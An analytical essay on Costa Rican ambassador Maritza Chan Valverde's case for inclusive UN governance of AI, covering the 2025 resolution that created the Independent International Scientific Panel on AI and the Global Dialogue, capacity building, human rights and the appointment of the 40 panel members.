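# Maritza Chan Valverde's case for inclusive AI governance at the United Nations

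## Chan Valverde's role and the UN bodies on AI

Maritza Chan Valverde is a Costa Rican career diplomat who served as her country's ambassador (formally, Permanent Representative) to the United Nations from August 2022 until 2026. In 2025 she and Spain's ambassador, Héctor Gómez Hernández, led the negotiations in which governments agreed to create two UN bodies on artificial intelligence: a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly meeting on how to govern the technology. The public case for that work is roughly that AI reaches every country, so every country should have a seat where governments discuss its rules, and that developing countries need skills, data and computing power before they can make much use of that seat. The case also includes the claims that policy should start from science and that a state as small as Costa Rica, with about five million people, can lead the effort.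 She has put rather little of this in her own words, since much of the relevant text is signed by two people or issued in a government's name.

### From arms control to AI

Chan Valverde started out in 1998 as a speechwriter for Costa Rica's president and moved to Washington in 2002 to work at the embassy and then at the mission to the Organization of American States. According to her official UN biography, *Ambassador Maritza Chan*, she was in New York from 2010 to 2015, when she was Costa Rica's lead negotiator on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. She returned to the UN as deputy ambassador in March 2020 and took over the mission on 15 August 2022. The UN's *New Permanent Representative of Costa Rica Presents Credentials* records that she was the first Costa Rican woman in the post since the country signed the UN Charter in 1945. In June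 2024 she presided over a review conference on the illicit trade in small arms, which ended with a consensus document. The same month, delegates elected her chair of the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, for the 2024–25 session.

In November 2024, midway through that term, Philémon Yang of Cameroon, then president of the General Assembly, named her and Gómez co-facilitators for the AI negotiations. Co-facilitators are the two ambassadors who run a UN negotiation and draft its text. Her biography lists no technical work on AI, but she had long experience getting governments with opposed interests to accept a single document.

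She no longer holds the post, although the biography still lists it as hers. At the end of May 2026, the new government of President Laura Fernández announced that Boris Marchegiani, a tourism businessman, would take over the New York mission. According to El Financiero's *Rodrigo Chaves criticó el ‘botín político’ con las embajadas*, Marchegiani was the largest contributor in 2025 to the party with which Fernández won the presidency. On 3 June, Fernández said she had decided to change the representative because she wanted a new direction. She said the mission had been sitting through debates on gender and same-sex marriage, and that she wanted no more of the 2030 Agenda, the UN's programme of sustainable development goals. Her remarks, as Herrera reported them in *¿Por qué Laura Fernández nombró en embajadas a personas sin carrera diplomática?* (2026), did not mention AI or Chan Valverde.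 Marchegiani was still ambassador in late November, when *Embajador ante ONU defiende candidatura de Rebeca Grynspan* (Villalobos, 2026) reported his defence of the Costa Rican candidate for UN Secretary-General.

The replacement is therefore poor evidence that Costa Rica has turned against what she negotiated. The two are still loosely connected, because a United Nations press release on the AI resolution presented the new bodies as a way to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides, which is the language of the agenda Fernández wants to leave behind.

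Chan Valverde's formal part in the AI work ended on 26 August 2025, when the Assembly adopted the resolution. She remained ambassador for at least nine more months, but others led the next stage. An admiring 2026 profile, SDG News' *H.E. Egriselda López and H.E. Rein Tammsaar*, credits the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia with shaping the first of the yearly meetings.

### What the General Assembly can decide

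Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, so Costa Rica's vote counts as much as China's. The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, requires a two-thirds majority on important questions, such as peace and security, the admission of members and the budget, and a simple majority on the rest. In practice, governments settle most texts beforehand in closed or semi-closed consultations, and many resolutions then pass without a vote.

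The Charter gives the Assembly power to discuss and recommend, so nearly everything it adopts is legally a recommendation. The Security Council, which has 15 members, five of them with a veto, can bind states, but only through certain decisions. A government that votes for an Assembly resolution and then ignores it has broken no treaty, and no court can make it comply.

Within the UN, however, the Assembly can create bodies, give them tasks, elect or appoint their members and set the organisation's budget, and those decisions take effect at once. The AI resolution mostly makes internal decisions of this kind, which is why it could create two institutions without binding any state. It could not require any government to pass an AI law or act on the experts' findings. The Assembly also has no direct authority over companies.

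The AI resolution differs from the Arms Trade Treaty, which belongs to Chan Valverde's earlier field. The Assembly adopted the treaty's text in April 2013, but the vote alone created no obligations. The treaty took effect in December 2014 and binds only the states that have joined it. States can't join the AI resolution in this way, because it contains nothing for a parliament to ratify.

Assembly resolutions can gradually acquire legal weight. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, accepted that a resolution may in some circumstances help prove that a rule of customary law exists or is forming. To do so, the resolution has to state a rule about how governments should behave. A text about who sits on a panel and when a meeting takes place provides little such evidence. Any influence the AI bodies gain will have to come from the quality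 of the experts' work and governments' willingness to attend.

### The Global Digital Compact, the Panel and the Dialogue

Chan Valverde and Gómez's assignment originated at the Summit of the Future, held in New York in September 2024. There the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad political declaration, and annexed to it the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. The Compact has the same legal standing as any other Assembly text, so its promises are political rather than legally binding. It covers AI and other subjects, including internet access, online safety and the handling of data. Spain's Foreign Ministry (2025), in *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations*, summarised its purpose as an inclusive digital future and an "open, free, and secure digital environment".

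In the Compact, governments promised to establish an independent scientific panel on AI and to start a global dialogue on AI governance. They left most of the design for later and asked the Assembly's president to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, which is why Spain was paired with Costa Rica. Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* describes the pair's job as identifying the "terms of reference and modalities" of both bodies. This meant finding out what governments would accept on each body's tasks, membership and working methods. The co-facilitators opened the talks on 17 January 2025 and had until the end of the Assembly's session that September.

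The result was resolution 79/325, which the Assembly published as *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning of* the two bodies (2025). It set up the following:

- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They do so by drawing together existing research, according to Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*, and the Panel has no power to regulate.
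- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of governments and stakeholders, meaning companies, researchers, campaign groups and affected communities. It lasts up to two days, in Geneva or New York, as Digital Watch explains in *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Participants compare experience and discuss cooperation; they do not negotiate binding rules.

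The Panel published a preliminary report before the first Dialogue met in 2026. The G77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, welcomed the report as one of the first substantive results of the new arrangements.

The Panel and the Dialogue do not cover military AI. The fourth revised draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), limited both to "the non-military domain". Governments discuss AI in weapons and warfare elsewhere, including in the First Committee, which approved a resolution on military AI in November 2024 while Chan Valverde was chair. Her remarks about autonomous weapons are therefore not evidence of what she wanted from the Panel.

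### What counts as evidence of her views

An ambassador who becomes a co-facilitator still represents her own government and takes instructions from it, but in the negotiation she is supposed to serve all 193 members. She and her colleague call the meetings, listen to delegations, write and revise a draft, and judge when it is ready. By diplomatic custom, she may explain the text, press governments to reach agreement, say why the subject matters and praise the outcome. She may not take a bloc's side on disputed wording, publicly blame a delegation for delays, or slip her own government's wishes into the draft. If Costa Rica wants to state a national position in the talks, another member of its mission will usually do it. If co-facilitators break these customs, delegations may stop trusting them and refuse to work from their draft.

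Chan Valverde's joint documents with Gómez are hard to use as evidence of her own views. Early in the process, the two issued an Elements Paper outlining what the two bodies might look like. CADE's *Elements Paper for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes it as based on consultations with member states and other stakeholders. A sentence in such a paper about the needs of developing countries might reflect her own conviction, but it might equally come from Gómez, a submission by a group of states, or a compromise that neither ambassador much liked.

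The covering letters reveal even less. On 17 July 2025 Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent every mission the fourth revised draft under a silence procedure, meaning that it would count as agreed unless a government objected before 1 p.m. the next day. The letter is courteous and formal, and the only opinion it expresses is the hope that the draft will find support. The president of the Assembly submitted the draft resolution, according to the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's draft *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Submitting it this way, without Costa Rica or Spain as a sponsor, presented it as the work of the whole membership.

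Joint texts still show what she was prepared to put her name to and place before every government. They can support a view she expressed elsewhere, but they cannot establish on their own that the view was hers.

Her few speeches and press remarks carry more weight. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, she said that the development of AI "affects all states and countries across the globe" and that with the decision the UN "reaffirms its central role in guaranteeing that AI will serve humanity", as reported by Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi news outlet. The first statement is close to a commonplace, though any argument that all states should have a say depends on it. The second is a stronger claim, since governments disagree about whether the UN should have a central role in AI at all. Even so, she was speaking as a co-facilitator on the day her text passed, when nobody would expect her to express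 reservations.

Material published by Chan Valverde and her mission also needs some discounting. The biography on the mission's pages calls her "a leading advocate" of governance frameworks for AI, but ambassadors' offices tend to describe their ambassadors favorably. *Costa Rica Concludes ECOSOC Vice-Presidency with Bureau Handover*, a post on her personal website, quotes her on "people-centered approaches" to development and humanitarian work, from her time as a vice-president of the UN's Economic and Social Council. The language resembles that of the AI debate, but the post does not discuss AI.

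In its address to the Assembly in September 2025, Costa Rica (2025) named three challenges to the UN's mission: nuclear weapons, the "triple planetary crisis" of climate, pollution and loss of nature, and the governance of AI. This shows that Chan Valverde's government backed the cause at the time, but not that she wrote the passage or would have ranked the dangers in the same way. National statements also reflect the priorities of the government in office. Marchegiani gave Costa Rica's speech a year later, and La Nación's *Rebeca Grynspan y Nicaragua marcaron el breve discurso ante la ONU* reported that the themes that stood out were the country's candidate for Secretary-General and the situation in Nicaragua.

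The longest magazine article on the two co-facilitators, Envoy's *Can the U.N. save us from the AI reckoning?* (2025), does not help establish Chan Valverde's own views. It introduces both ambassadors and includes a photograph of them with the Secretary-General, but then refers mostly to "the ambassador", meaning Gómez. The interview took place at the Spanish mission, and the article quotes him throughout. Its warning against relying on a company, a university or a single country to convene the world on AI is his.

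## Why the UN, and why developing countries must take part

Chan Valverde's argument for inclusive AI governance starts from the fact that AI affects every country, but few countries build it or belong to the groups that discuss its rules. The UN, by contrast, already has a seat for all of them. To make use of that seat, governments also need capacity building (help with skills, data and computing power). Human rights give countries with very different politics a common standard for judging AI. Several parts of this argument appear only in texts she negotiated or in statements by her government and other developing countries.

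### Her remarks of 26 August 2025

The clearest source is her speech just after the General Assembly adopted the resolution. In the UN's automatic transcript, *General Assembly* (2025), Costa Rica's representative speaks "on behalf of Spain and Costa Rica". Aletihad identified the speaker as Chan Valverde, but the remarks are formally joint, and Gómez shared even her best-known lines on AI. The transcript is also unofficial, so its exact wording should not carry much weight.

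She described the Panel and the Dialogue as the first two pillars of a new multilateral architecture for AI. She spoke about AI's global reach and the UN's central role, and said the UN would help to "bridge the digital divide" and allow countries to share the benefits. She also said the two bodies would give all states an urgently needed place to exchange scientific knowledge. She did not mention capacity building, human rights or the number of countries missing from other forums.

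Accounts of other events add little about Chan Valverde's views. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2024) invited governments to the opening consultation on 17 January 2025, promising an outline of the way forward, but the Spanish Foreign Ministry's account of that meeting quotes neither ambassador. In February the two attended the AI Action Summit in Paris, then went to Geneva for briefings with national delegates and UN agencies. The ministry's *Ambassador Héctor Gómez participates in the Artificial Intelligence Summit in Paris* (2025) mentions that Chan Valverde was there but reports none of her views.

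Chan Valverde starts from the claim that AI affects everyone, but this does not by itself give everyone a say. American interest rates affect every country too, and nobody proposes that the General Assembly should discuss them before the Federal Reserve acts. Her argument also needs the premise that countries can't protect themselves from other people's decisions about AI by acting alone. *Gobernanza de la IA en beneficio de la Humanidad* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts convened before the Compact, gives reasons for this premise. It argues that AI's raw materials, from minerals to training data, come from all over the world, that companies deploy general-purpose systems across borders, and that the harm from bad decisions is likely to be global. The experts also feared that countries would compete by lowering their standards. Chan Valverde's speech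 does not include this reasoning, though it is compatible with it.

### The countries outside the forums

The figures behind the claim of exclusion come from the same report. The advisory body checked which countries had endorsed seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118, mainly in the Global South, took part in none. These included 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one of 23 Eastern European states was missing from every initiative, and none of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states.

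The figures are striking, but they depend on the sample. It consisted of:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and those of the G20 (both 2019);
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024);
- a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI;
- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers;
- the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024).

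Several of these groups restrict their membership, which helps explain why most countries were outside them and why only the seven G7 members had a full score. The advisory body also left out regional initiatives, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, where developing countries were more likely to appear. The count therefore shows that 118 governments were missing from the rich countries' discussions, not that they had no AI discussions at all.

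The 2024 figure predates the Paris summit, the Panel and the Dialogue, and there seems to be no newer count on the same basis. Costa Rica is an awkward example of exclusion because it adopted the OECD's AI principles in May 2019, two years before it joined the organisation.

Her government supports the related claim that few countries build AI. Costa Rica's foreign minister, André Tinoco (2025), told the Assembly that AI could make knowledge more widely available but could also divide countries into "those who have access and those who do not". In announcing a July 2025 press briefing with Chan Valverde and Gómez, the United Nations put the number of people without the opportunities of the internet at about 2.7 billion (*At General Assembly, Member States strive to enhance global governance*, 2025). Neither statement is in Chan Valverde's own words.

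### What a seat at the UN provides

Costa Rica and Nepal don't need an invitation to take part at the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres made this point in July 2026 when he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", the United Nations reported. Chan Valverde's claim that the UN had reaffirmed its "central role" is more ambitious about the institution, though less explicit about participation by every country.

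The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, gives the Dialogue a fairly modest role. Its discussions are meant to help AI contribute to sustainable development and to close digital divides. The agenda has seven headings: safe and trustworthy systems; gaps in capacity; AI's social, economic, cultural and other effects; compatibility between national approaches; human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight; and open-source software, data and models. On the day of adoption, Russia pointed out that military AI was excluded. André Tinoco, by contrast, asked for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Costa Rica's government therefore wanted binding law for the most dangerous military uses while it helped to create a forum for discussing civilian ones.

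A seat also doesn't give every country the same influence. For the consultation of 14 March 2025, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) gave priority to groups and coalitions, and allowed their speakers five minutes, compared with three for individual states. This is normal UN practice, and without it 193 speeches would fill more than a day. But it means a small mission gets most of its influence through a bloc. Kenya's diplomats spoke for the G77 throughout the eight months of talks.

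The bloc, formally the Group of 77 and China, is only partly suited to this purpose, because China has some of the world's leading AI companies while some other members have hardly any AI researchers. Such different countries can most easily agree on sovereignty, technology transfer and finance. Their common position is likely to be vaguer on what AI companies should have to do. The case for universal seats still stands, because many of these countries would otherwise have no voice at all. But equal votes at the UN do not remove the inequality between AI producers and everyone else, some of which exists within the bloc itself.

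### Capacity building without a budget

Capacity building mattered more to the G77 than anything else in the text. When the resolution passed, the Group of 77 (2025), with Iraq as its speaker, warned other governments not to mistake its flexibility for "a willingness to compromise on our core priorities", and named capacity building as the first of them. Chan Valverde spoke that day of closing the digital divide but did not mention capacity building as the means of doing so. In 2024 she had also called for the inclusion of developing economies in science, which is close to a demand for capacity building but narrower.

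The resolution has two main provisions on building AI capacity. The Dialogue's mandate includes discussing gaps in capacity, with the aim of using existing programmes to bridge AI divides, widen access to AI applications and build high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries. A separate paragraph encourages UN agencies to take account of the two bodies' work when they help countries with AI, "within their respective mandates and resources". Neither provision obliges anyone to give developing countries data centres, training or money.

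The advisory body had proposed more, including a global fund for AI and a network for capacity development. The resolution created neither. It asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue from existing resources, and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which they must disclose. These contributions are supposed to cover, among other things, travel for participants from developing countries.

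The UN Secretariat's cost estimate, read out minutes before the adoption, shows the gap. Officials estimated that part of the new work would cost $12,800 in 2025 and $60,000 to $100,000 a year from 2026. They excluded travel and daily allowances for Panel members, experts and people attending meetings because they assumed donors would pay. They could not yet estimate the cost of the meetings themselves, and said that carrying out the mandate would depend on the UN having enough cash. The British delegate regretted that governments were deciding without full knowledge of the costs.

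These sums pay for administration. A government that wants to send two specialists to Geneva must pay their fares itself or find a donor, before it even considers computing power. The argument that countries need capacity as well as a seat therefore counts both for and against the text Chan Valverde negotiated. The co-facilitators probably could not have obtained a fund, because the resolution needed the agreement of governments that wanted to contain costs. The G77 decided that two bodies without a fund were better than none.

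### Human rights as a common standard

The evidence for this part of her case is the thinnest. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, recorded a podcast with her. Its description, *Democracy and Human Rights in a Changing World*, lists AI governance among her subjects and calls democracy, human rights and gender equality essential to a more just international order. This is the institute's summary of a conversation, not a statement by her that human rights should be the measure of AI.

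The joint text, resolution 79/325, gives firmer support because governments used it to put "respect for and protection and promotion of human rights" on the Dialogue's agenda, along with human oversight of AI in line with international law. The advisory body had wanted to go further and anchor AI governance in human rights law.

Such a standard is attractive because governments don't have to invent it. Every UN member has ratified at least one of the core human rights treaties, and rules on privacy, discrimination and fair trials apply whether an official or a computer program makes the decision. A country with no AI law can still object when an AI system refuses people benefits because of their ethnicity.

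It is less certain that governments share the standard in practice. The European Union's speaker raised AI's effect on human rights at the adoption. The G77 did not use the phrase "human rights" in its statement that day, or in its longer one at the Geneva Dialogue, where it spoke instead of international law, safeguards against discrimination and national sovereignty. Iran wanted AI to respect national regulations and cultural diversity, which a government could use as a reason to reject outside criticism. The United States dissociated itself from the resolution's references to gender. Campaign groups, which might have pressed harder on rights, had limited access to the talks. Governments agreed to discuss human rights but did not settle how far these should constrain what a state does with AI at home.

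### Nabil's case for a limited role

During the talks, Ryan Nabil, director of technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a research group in Washington, wrote to the co-facilitators, mainly to warn against giving the UN too large a role. In *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role* (2025), dated 21 February, he argued that the UN lacks the legal mechanisms and "enforcement capacity" to impose AI rules, and that governments are better placed to fit policy to their own economies and political systems. He warned that if the Dialogue aimed at binding instruments or one model for all countries, it would damage its credibility and neglect the things it could do well. He suggested that formal agreements might come from smaller groups of like-minded states.

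Nabil also wanted the UN to avoid repeating the work of the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the Internet Governance Forum. For the Panel, he put merit ahead of regional representation.

But much of the letter supports Chan Valverde's conclusion. Nabil considered the UN one of the few places where states with different outlooks and levels of development could discuss AI at all. He thought this especially valuable for small and medium-sized developing countries, which often lack AI infrastructure and regulators and are underrepresented elsewhere. He also recommended help with regulatory capacity. For example, he suggested that countries give one another access to their regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

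The resolution is close to what Nabil asked for, because the Dialogue cannot make binding rules and the Panel's reports are to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". There is no sign that his letter caused this, and the United States and others had their own reasons for wanting a weak mandate. The remaining disagreement is over Chan Valverde's phrase "central role". Nabil could accept most of it if she meant that the UN should be the place where everyone meets, but neither he nor the United States could accept it if she meant that the UN should be the main source of rules.

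The American delegate, whom the transcript does not name, praised the co-facilitators on 26 August but rejected attempts by global bodies "to assert undue influence over AI governance". The delegate also saw no need for the Dialogue to produce agreed areas of common understanding. Argentina dissociated itself from the resolution. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reports that all 193 members reached consensus, which is true only in the UN's procedural sense that nobody called for a vote. In 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's members, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

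### Slow and unable to bind

A harder objection is that universal forums are too slow for AI and have no power over the states and companies that build it. The timetable partly supports this. Governments promised the Dialogue in September 2024, and it first met more than 21 months later. The first attempt to agree on common priorities is due in 2027. An AI company can release several generations of a model in that time.

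In September 2026, after the first Dialogue, Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, complained of much the same problem in *La IA avanza más rápido que sus reglas*. They wrote that the scientists who study AI's risks and the diplomats who negotiate responses were still working separately, with no structured way to talk to each other. The Panel and the Dialogue were supposed to provide one. The admission is significant because Bogantes Zamora is a minister in one of the two countries that led the negotiations.

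The lack of binding force is a weaker objection to the UN than it first appears, because most of the alternatives lack it too. Of the seven initiatives in the advisory body's sample, only the Council of Europe's work led to a treaty, and that binds only the states that ratify it. The others are principles and declarations. If voluntary texts are worth having when 30 governments write them, they still have value when 193 take part, though they may well be vaguer.

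The Dialogue could be useful even if the UN has no power over companies. A government can already decide what a bank, a hospital or a police force may use on its own territory, but many governments lack staff who can test a system or recognise a bad contract. A forum that spread these skills would help governments use the powers they already have. This seems to me the best argument for the Dialogue, but it again depends on capacity building, for which governments provided no money.

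### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026, and its preparation was open by UN standards. According to the United Nations (2026), six months of consultations produced more than 1,500 written submissions, with contributions from every regional group. The four themes included human rights and bridging AI divides.

Costa Rica had a visible part. A letter from the co-chairs, United Nations (2026), named Bogantes Zamora and Finlay as co-leads for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which gave them a role in preparing and opening that discussion. Bogantes Zamora argued there that effective governance was "not uniformity, but the ability to connect different approaches", as eTrade for all reported. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, similarly asked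 for compatible rules that would leave each country room to try its own.

Developing countries could also point to some influence over the terms of the debate. The Group of 77 (2026) welcomed the Panel's preliminary report as confirming what developing countries had warned for years, that computing power, data, models and expertise remain highly concentrated and that AI may deepen existing inequalities without sustained investment. The bloc described the next AI divide as one of "access to the capacity to shape technology", which goes well beyond being able to use a chatbot.

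Santosh Sidgel (2026), in *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, found the Geneva meeting useful and noted significant participation from developing countries. But he thought that their circumstances received less attention than AI's opportunities, and that participants said little about Indigenous communities, people with disabilities or AI's environmental harms. Sidgel runs a digital rights group in Nepal, and he could attend because a project of the Global Network Initiative and an Indian university centre supported him. His account is one participant's impression, but his reliance on outside support fits what the resolution's drafters had assumed about donors.

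On resources, the meeting mostly produced requests. The G77 asked for permanent capacity building and for voluntary financing schemes to begin operating, and proposed judging the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gained "knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships". The South Centre called for the global AI fund that the advisory body had proposed two years earlier, and for measurable, auditable results. It put the claim that a seat is not enough more bluntly, arguing that countries which receive AI tools but lack the skills to use them are still excluded.

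At a side event on Latin America and the Caribbean, delegates from the Cayman Islands said that AI companies were arriving but local people lacked the training for the jobs, which went to outsiders, some of them from the United States. According to notes by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026), participants cited Costa Rica as a precedent for clear AI policies, and the region still needed monitoring, policy discussion, assistance and training.

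The two-day meeting was unlikely to settle the question of funding, and it had no budget to distribute. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, when its co-chairs must also seek agreement among governments on priorities for AI governance. Sidgel has urged developing countries to settle their common positions before then. The results will inform the review of the Global Digital Compact, during which the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

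## Science as the basis for policy

Chan Valverde set out her view of science and diplomacy in a speech on 20 September 2024, two days before governments adopted the Global Digital Compact and two months before she became a co-facilitator. The speech does not mention AI, but it is in her own voice, so it is better evidence of how she sees the role of experts than the documents she later signed with Gómez.

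### The seabed and the satellites

Chan Valverde told a UN side event that Costa Rica's mission helped to organise that she had believed since the start of her career that "scientific evidence must inform diplomatic decisions". The transcript is published with Digital Watch's *Building Bridges through Science Diplomacy* (2024).

Her main example was a claim to part of the Pacific Ocean floor. Under Article 76 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state can gain exclusive rights over seabed beyond its usual limit of 200 nautical miles if field data show that the seabed has the required form and geology. In December 2020 Costa Rica and Ecuador made a joint submission for an area between Cocos Island and the Galápagos. Geologists, volcanologists and biologists worked on it with the diplomats. She said the submission came at the end of a decade of negotiation and called it a milestone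 towards the marine conservation corridor that the two countries share with Colombia and Panama.

Her second example was space. Governments have discussed using Earth observation satellites to check whether states keep to peace and security treaties, and she thought such data could build trust and even inform the Security Council. She also warned that some equipment has two uses. A craft designed to clear debris, for example, may have a robotic arm that could damage another country's satellite. In her view, the people who build and operate these systems should therefore help governments write the rules. She also said that UN peacekeepers often lack the technical staff to document illicit weapons.

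She ended by asking that "developing economies and underrepresented regions" be included, so that "they will not or we will not be left behind". The change from "they" to "we" is a reminder that she spoke for one of those countries.

### What carries over to AI

Seabed policy is unusually easy to base on science. The law specifies in advance what the data must show, Costa Rica and Ecuador wanted the same result and could gather the data they needed, and the ocean floor changes little during a survey. By contrast, no treaty specifies what researchers must find in an AI system before governments restrict it. Experts who agree on how often a model gives dangerous answers can still disagree about whether to allow the model. AI companies also hold much of the evidence about their own products.

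Satellite verification doesn't transfer well either, because there is no general AI treaty to verify. Her point about equipment with two uses does apply to AI, since a model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or a criminal exploit them. Her advice to consult the developers also applies, but many of the people who know the technology best work for companies with a stake in the rules, a problem she did not discuss.

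She connected expert evidence with AI more directly on 13 October 2025, in a speech mostly about how the UN creates new tasks for itself. Chan (2025) said the Secretary-General's reports that people read and use are those with expert analysis, and that reports on new topics like AI had "sparked real debate because they offered insight, not just aggregation". She contrasted them with the UN's regular compilations of governments' opinions, which attract little interest. She did not name the AI reports or give readership figures, and she can't have been praising the Panel's work because it had no members yet. Still, her remark suggests a practical reason for wanting such a body, since a small mission without AI specialists can use a good analysis far more easily than a collection of national statements.

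### Choosing the 40 members

Under resolution 79/325, the Secretary-General publishes criteria and an open call for candidates. He must consider governments' nominations but need not accept them. He then recommends a list of 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. António Guterres opened the call in October 2025 and announced his list on 4 February 2026, according to IISD (2026). Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* (2026) reports that two UN agencies, ITU (telecommunications) and UNESCO (education, science and culture), reviewed more than 2,600 candidates with the UN's digital technology office.

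The UN General Assembly set these conditions:

- Members need outstanding expertise in AI or a related field. The list must balance regions and genders and take account of countries at different levels of technological development.
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.
- Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so.
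- One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country.

The rule on conflicts of interest is weaker than it looks because it does not specify which interests disqualify a candidate and does not require the UN to publish the disclosures.

The Panel may publish one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when it sees a need. Its co-chairs can also brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The early Elements Paper from Chan Valverde and Gómez proposed a broader role for the Panel. According to CADE's summary, the Panel would have monitored coming developments and initiated research on gaps in capacity building, and the Dialogue would have suggested subjects for it to assess. None of this is in the final text, which restricts the Panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and leaves research on capacity building to UN agencies.

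Developing countries probably lost the most from the change. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its preliminary July report that evidence on AI's impacts comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings. The panel's experts have no mandate to commission studies, so if nobody has studied AI's effects in Nepal's clinics, they have nothing to synthesise.

### Evidence without recommendations

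The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. When they briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026, several delegations asked whether the Panel would recommend policies. Bengio said no, because if it did, it would "be very quickly politicized" and would struggle to keep to the facts (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Governments were to bring their own values and choices to the Dialogue.

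AI models that anyone can download show why this division makes sense. A government can run such a model on its own computers and keep sensitive data in the country, and no foreign company can cut off its access. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't see or stop misuse. Scientists can describe both effects, but how much risk to accept in return for independence is a political choice, and Costa Rica might choose differently from France.

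Governments disagreed about whether the Panel should recommend policies. The G77 asked for "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China also wanted practical ones. India, which had aligned itself with the G77's statement, told the Panel to avoid policy prescription. The preliminary report contains mild advice. It calls for investment to widen AI's coverage of languages and cultures, and suggests that a global fund for AI may help close the AI divide.

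### The vote of February 2026

The Assembly appointed all 40 candidates on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", the United Nations reported. Its delegate appealed to national sovereignty and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also warned against attempts to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

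The panel may not even recommend a policy, so the charge of regulation doesn't fit. The objection about competence deserves more attention, since an official scientific account can shape what governments later regard as reasonable, and the United States has the most AI companies that could lose from that. Even so, any government can ignore the panel's reports, so they intrude little on sovereignty. Guterres argued the opposite, that independent science would let all states "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

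Ukraine made a narrower complaint about the expert nominated by Russia. Its delegate said the expert had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which raised a possible conflict of interest. Spain's representative, speaking also for Costa Rica, welcomed the appointments and said AI required governance frameworks "that no State can build by itself".

In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance, which included support for the Panel and the Dialogue, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure, and that the European Union thought the draft tried to influence a separate UN process in advance. The vote is therefore weak evidence that governments have turned against the experts,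 but it does show how easily a body with a scientific mandate can be drawn into a diplomatic dispute.

### Regional balance and expertise

The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight are from Africa, one is from Spain and none is from Costa Rica. Institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models that the Panel's report counts for 2025, yet nationals of the two countries hold a tenth of the seats. Choosing the 40 people closest to the most advanced systems would have produced a different panel. Nabil had urged the UN to put merit ahead of regional representation.

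Regional balance probably reduces the Panel's expertise only slightly. There were thousands of candidates for 40 places, so the selectors could ask for both distinction and regional spread. The Panel also has to assess AI in farming, schools, labour markets and children's lives, where knowing how to train a large model is of limited use. Members from countries with little AI research may be the first to notice that a finding rests entirely on American or European data. Ressa told the Assembly that the experts found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines on most issues. She also said that consensus had pushed the text towards the centre, so governments should read it as the minimum level of the members' concern.

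However, nationality is a crude measure of perspective. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries in 2025, counted four panel members with primary positions at large American technology companies. Only two panel members sit as Americans, so at least two of the four count towards another country's share.

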